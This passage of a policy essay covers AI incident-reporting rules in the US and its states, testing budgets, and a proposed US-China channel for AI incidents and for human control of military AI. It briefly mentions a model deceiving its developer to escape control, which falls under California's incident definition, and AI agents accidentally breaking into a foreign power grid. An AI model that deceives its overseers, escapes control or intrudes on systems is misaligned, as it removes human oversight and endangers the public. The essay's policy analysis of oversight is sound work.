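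The United States has no equivalent national rule. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The White House accord does not require reports to regulators or set deadlines. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system, but the force is not a regulator.

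Some states have acted on their own. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. It also protects safety employees who report grave dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting limit.

Much depends on how an incident is defined. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior. A leak that killed 66 people would plainly qualify under a rule like this. The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions killed nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether either one counts. A duty that applies only after people are hurt or killed is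 badly suited to AI accidents, because the victims may not know that anything has happened.

Companies object that a lower reporting threshold would overwhelm officials with trivial reports and expose weaknesses to attackers. Both problems can be addressed, for example with a confidential first report and a fuller public one after the repair. Requiring every company in a country to report also weakens one competitive reason for silence, because an honest company no longer looks worse than a domestic rival that reports nothing, though it can still look worse than a foreign rival without the same duty.

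Incident reports are useful only if someone can assess them. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main American federal center for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British government's institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. The American government may therefore have to rely on companies' own accounts of incidents, even where the law requires companies to report them.

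### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "SI" and Beijing calls it "AI".

The channel addresses a danger that Sverdlovsk's residents did not face. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid by mistake, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American computers and could reasonably suspect an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that nothing deliberate was happening. A quick explanation might keep an accident from leading to retaliation.

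Such a channel might also protect a liar. A government that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway agent, and the other side could not tell without records from the laboratory. Washington may not have those records either, since federal law does not make the company hand them over. In China the government has broad power over technology companies, but according to Lee and Hedlin several ministries share the supervision and no specialized AI safety institute coordinates it. A channel would be much more useful if it carried evidence, such as logs that outside experts have checked, instead of assurances.

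Neither announcement defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the term includes a stolen model or a market crash, and who will answer at each end. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Older military contacts show how slowly such a habit can form. In December, The Korea Times reported slow progress on a memorandum to prevent accidents between the two armed forces, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

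The two leaders went a little further in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had weighed a computer's recommendation or merely approved it.

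A stricter agreement seems distant. Trump opposes global regulation of AI, and the Brookings scholar Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Some people would welcome that, because a country that honored limits on AI while its rival cheated could lose a military advantage it might not regain. American negotiators accepted the BWC without inspections partly because they had already decided that biological weapons had little military use. Neither the American nor the Chinese government thinks that about AI, so each would have more to lose from an agreement it could not check.
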